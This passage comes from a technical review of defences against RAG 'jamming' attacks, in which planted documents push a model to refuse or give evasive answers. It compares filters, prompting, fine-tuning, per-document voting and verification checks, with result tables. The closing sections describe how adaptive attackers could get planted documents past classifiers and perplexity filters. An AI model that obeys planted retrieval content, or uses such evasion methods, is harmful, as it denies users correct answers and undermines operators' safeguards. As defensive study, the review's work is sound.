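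Li and colleagues tested a stricter form of the same idea, a relevance filter. GPT-5.2 scored how relevant each retrieved passage was to the question, and the system dropped any passage that scored below 0.5. The filter helped somewhat on HotpotQA, but attackers write blockers to be relevant, so relevance scores are a weak way to detect them. The filter also requires an extra model call for each passage.

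TrustRAG first removes unusually tight clusters of documents, because several texts planted for the same question often have very similar embeddings. It then removes documents that conflict with the model's internal knowledge. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, TrustRAG cut the success rate of all three blocker methods to 1% or less. However, that benchmark plants five texts per question, which can form a cluster. A single blocker can't, so only the second step can catch it, and that step depends on the model's internal knowledge.

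Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that a model can't have learned in training. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, a loss of four fifths of the correct answers. A question about one hotel's boiler is more like these questions than like one about a famous fact from Wikipedia, because the model is unlikely to have learned the answer in training.

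### Prompts that make the generator weigh its evidence

Two of the benchmark's defences change how the generator uses its documents. InstructRAG has the generator explain how the retrieved documents lead to an answer. AstuteRAG has it write down relevant information from its training, then reconcile this with the documents.

The next table shows how the benchmark's seven defences performed on Natural Questions. The three middle columns give the share of questions blocked. The last column gives accuracy in the test of Phantom, an attack that blocks questions containing a chosen word. The retriever returned none of Phantom's planted texts in the undefended system, so this column roughly shows how much each defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

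| Defence | Injected instruction | Model-written text | Optimised text | Accuracy in the Phantom test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87% | 59% | 99% |
| InstructRAG | 7% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 8% | 1% | 0% | 95% |
| TrustRAG | 1% | 1% | 0% | 82% |
| RobustRAG | 53% | 11% | 11% | 84% |
| Paraphrasing | 88% | 97% | 55% | 69% |
| Perplexity filter | 85% | 88% | 63% | 96% |
| Embedding-length filter | 85% | 87% | 63% | 96% |

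Zhang and colleagues conclude that, except for paraphrasing, changes to prompts and retrieval are highly effective against denial of service, while detectors do little. Paraphrasing also appeared to have the largest drawback, though the questions in the Phantom test contained a trigger, which may have made them unusually hard to reword.

InstructRAG looks best on these figures, with almost no loss of accuracy in the Phantom test and at most 7% of questions blocked. But fewer refusals did not always mean more correct answers. Under the three attacks, the system with InstructRAG answered 78% to 81% of questions correctly, but another 14% to 22% of its replies were neither correct nor refusals, so some users may now get a confident wrong answer instead of "I don't know".

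The benchmark's questions also suit defences that let the model use its memory, but memory would not help with questions about a company's internal documents. Most jamming attacks place a single blocker among four genuine documents. A test in that setting would be easier for these prompts in one way and harder in another, because each planted text would have to be stronger to succeed at all.

### Training the generator to ignore commands

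StruQ and SecAlign put the operator's instructions and the retrieved data in separate parts of the prompt, then fine-tune the model to obey only commands in the first part. StruQ trains the model to give the right response even when the data contains a planted command. SecAlign does the same and also trains the model to make the attacker's preferred response less likely.

Shafran and colleagues tested both on three models, using 20 Natural Questions queries per model. The table shows the jamming rates for the refusal that claims insufficient information.

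| Model | Attack | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Optimised text | 60% | 80% | 15% |
| Llama-7B | Injected instruction | 45% | 60% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Optimised text | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Injected instruction | 55% | 15% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Optimised text | 35% | 50% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Injected instruction | 70% | 20% | 0% |

StruQ sharply reduced the injected instruction's success rate on two of the models but not on Llama-7B, so the researchers' statement that it defeats instruction injection is too strong. StruQ gave no protection against the optimised text. Averaged over all three models and three types of refusal, the optimised text succeeded 42% of the time without a defence, 56% with StruQ and 11% with SecAlign.

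With only 20 questions, each one changes a rate by five percentage points, so small differences mean little. A rate of 5% has a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 25%. SecAlign's effect is large and consistent enough to be real, but the test is too small to show how much risk remains.

Shafran and colleagues note that a model trained with SecAlign may ignore legitimate instructions too, though they did not measure the quality of its answers. Both methods require fine-tuning the generator, which many operators who rent a commercial model cannot do.

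It is also unclear how much SecAlign would help against blockers that contain no commands. SecAlign made the optimised text less successful even though that text contains no readable instruction, so its effect is not limited to obvious injection. But TabooRAG presents its invented risk as evidence, and a generator that correctly treats the document as data may still rely on it. DEJA is a mixed case because one of its published examples comes close to an instruction, with a sentence about how replies should handle the supposed ambiguity.

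### A separate answer from each document

RobustRAG limits how much any one document can affect the final answer. The generator answers the question once for each retrieved document, using only that document, and the system combines the answers. With five retrieved documents, a single blocker can spoil one answer but can't affect the other four.

Jung and colleagues explain that the defence assumes fewer than k/2 of the retrieved documents are malicious. For k = 5, that means at most two, so a single blocker document is within the limit. Staying within the limit does not guarantee an answer, because the genuine documents still have to supply one.

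Suppose that in a simplified vote, one blocker document produces a refusal, some of the four genuine documents contain the full answer, and the rest lead to "I don't know". The operator could ignore refusals, count them as votes, or ignore them but require at least two matching answers.

| Genuine documents with the answer | Refusals ignored | Refusals counted as votes | Two matching answers required |
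|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Answered | Answered, 4 to 1 | Answered |
| 3 | Answered | Answered, 3 to 2 | Answered |
| 2 | Answered | Refused, 2 to 3 | Answered |
| 1 | Answered | Refused, 1 to 4 | Refused |

Ignoring refusals gives the best protection against jamming. A blocker that only refuses then has no effect once it is in the prompt, even if only one genuine document contains the answer. But the rule is risky when the planted document gives a false answer. If only one genuine document contains the correct answer, the vote is tied, and if that document has dropped out of the top five, the false answer wins. Requiring two matching answers prevents a single document from deciding the result, but the system then cannot answer any question that only one document covers, even without an attack.

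In the hotel example, all four genuine documents support the same conclusion, so any of the rules would work. The choice of rule matters more on the benchmark's original Natural Questions corpus, where usually only one retrieved text supports the answer. In HotpotQA, no single document often contains the whole answer. The system must also call the generator five times instead of once, then combine the results.

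In the benchmark, about four of the five retrieved texts were planted on average, but RobustRAG can tolerate only two. RobustRAG nevertheless cut the success rate of the model-written text from 87% to 11% and that of the optimised text from 59% to 11%. The injected instruction still succeeded 53% of the time. A test with one blocker per question would show more directly how the guarantee works against jamming.

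A soft failure might cause more trouble than a refusal in such a vote. If the blocker leads to a fluent reply saying the matter is disputed, the system needs a rule for whether to count it as an answer. Treating it as one wrong answer among five should limit the damage, but a model that writes the final reply from all five might still mention the dispute.

### Checking a refusal

A system can also inspect its reply before showing it to the user. Li and colleagues tested refusal verification, in which GPT-5.2 reads the question, the retrieved documents and the refusal, and decides whether the documents justify refusing. The attack counts as successful only if GPT-5.2 accepts the refusal.

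The verifier accepted at least 96% of the refusals TabooRAG caused on every question set. It was given the same invented safety record as the generator, which made the refusals look reasonable. The test also favoured the defence by counting a rejected refusal as a failed attack, even though the user still wouldn't have an answer until the system tried again. The check requires an extra model call for each refusal, including genuine ones.

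### Checking an evasive reply

Zhang and colleagues tested three checks against DEJA's evasive replies. Self-RAG uses a model trained to evaluate its own retrieval and writing. Chain-of-Verification has the model check its draft and revise it. Citation checking tests whether the sources support the reply.

| Check | Natural Questions | FiQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% soft, 0% hard | 95% soft, 0% hard | 82% soft, 4% hard |
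| Self-RAG | 67% soft, 9% hard | 68% soft, 24% hard | 60% soft, 25% hard |
| Chain-of-Verification | 62% soft, 1% hard | 77% soft, 0% hard | 57% soft, 8% hard |
| Citation checking | 86% soft, 0% hard | 93% soft, 0% hard | 82% soft, 5% hard |

Chain-of-Verification did best, reducing the combined rate of soft and hard failures on HotpotQA from 86% to 66%. Self-RAG also produced far fewer evasive replies, but replaced many of them with refusals. Its total failure rate on FiQA was 92%, only slightly below the 95% without a check. The refusals could still help users, who would at least know that the answer was missing.

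Citation checking changed little because it confirms that a source supports a statement but doesn't test whether the source is right. The planted document states that the matter is disputed, so a reply that reports the dispute has a valid citation.

Zhang and colleagues report no results for these checks when there is no attack. Some of Self-RAG's refusals may therefore come from its different model, and the checks may have removed some honest hedging along with the evasive replies. An operator would want to know whether the checks make the system overconfident, particularly on FiQA's financial questions.

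### Trying again without a suspect document

When a system refuses to answer a question, it could try again several times, leaving out a different document each time. If removing one document turns the refusal into an answer, that document is suspect. In the hotel example, the assistant would still refuse if it left out a genuine review, but would warn about cold showers if it left out the planted one. This defence is a proposal, and the tests described above did not include it.

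The cost depends on how often the system refuses without an attack. If it refuses a share f of its questions and retries all five ways each time, it makes

1 + 5f

generator calls per question on average. In the TabooRAG study, GPT-5.2 without an attack failed to answer 46% of the Natural Questions queries, 23.5% of those from MS-MARCO and 67.5% of those from HotpotQA. The averages would be 3.3, 2.2 and 4.4 calls. An attacker could exploit this by causing refusals just to run up the bill.

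The method also fails if two blockers reach the prompt, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Evasive replies would not trigger a retry unless the system could reliably recognise them. The most serious problem is that a genuine warning has the same effect as a blocker. If the system removes a real recall notice for contaminated tea, it may recommend the brand. Showing the user the suspect document, or sending it to a person for review, would be safer than discarding it automatically and giving the new answer.

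### Attackers who know the defence

In most of these tests, the attacker wrote the planted documents without knowing about the defence. The results may therefore overstate how well a defence works against an attacker who can study it in advance. Prompt-Guard and the two admission classifiers are free to download. TabooRAG's attacker already discards drafts that rank too low on a private copy of the system, and could also discard drafts that fail one of these classifiers. Li and colleagues did not try this, but it would take little extra effort.

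Shafran and colleagues note that an attacker could evade a perplexity filter by adding a requirement for natural text to the search for a jamming document. The later *Adversarial Decoding* study got most of its planted documents past a perplexity filter in a similar way.

CamoDocs was designed to defeat TrustRAG, the copied-question filter and several other defences. Jung and colleagues leave out the copied question, mix ordinary text about the subject into each planted document, and change some of its words so that the documents' embeddings lie further apart. With ten planted documents per question, the attack produced its chosen false answer 62% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 55% on Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over seven defences on HotpotQA. An attacker could probably use the same disguise to flood the results with refusals, but the study covers only false answers.

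Tests of defences against false answers can't establish how well those defences work against jamming. *DenialRAG* tests five defences against false answers from a single planted document, but explicitly excludes attacks on availability. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, InstructRAG stopped nearly all the jamming attacks but let 36% to 62% of the false-answer attacks succeed. A model can recover from "the answer is unknown" by finding the answer elsewhere, whereas it may repeat a planted false answer.

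Defences that use information from outside the document are harder to evade by trial and error. An attacker can rewrite a review until it passes a text filter, but can't easily give a new account a five-year history or get several independent guests to support the review. A site could give an unverified review less weight instead of deleting it, for example by never letting it be the only reason for a refusal. That rule would also delay an honest newcomer's warning about a faulty boiler until a second guest confirmed it.
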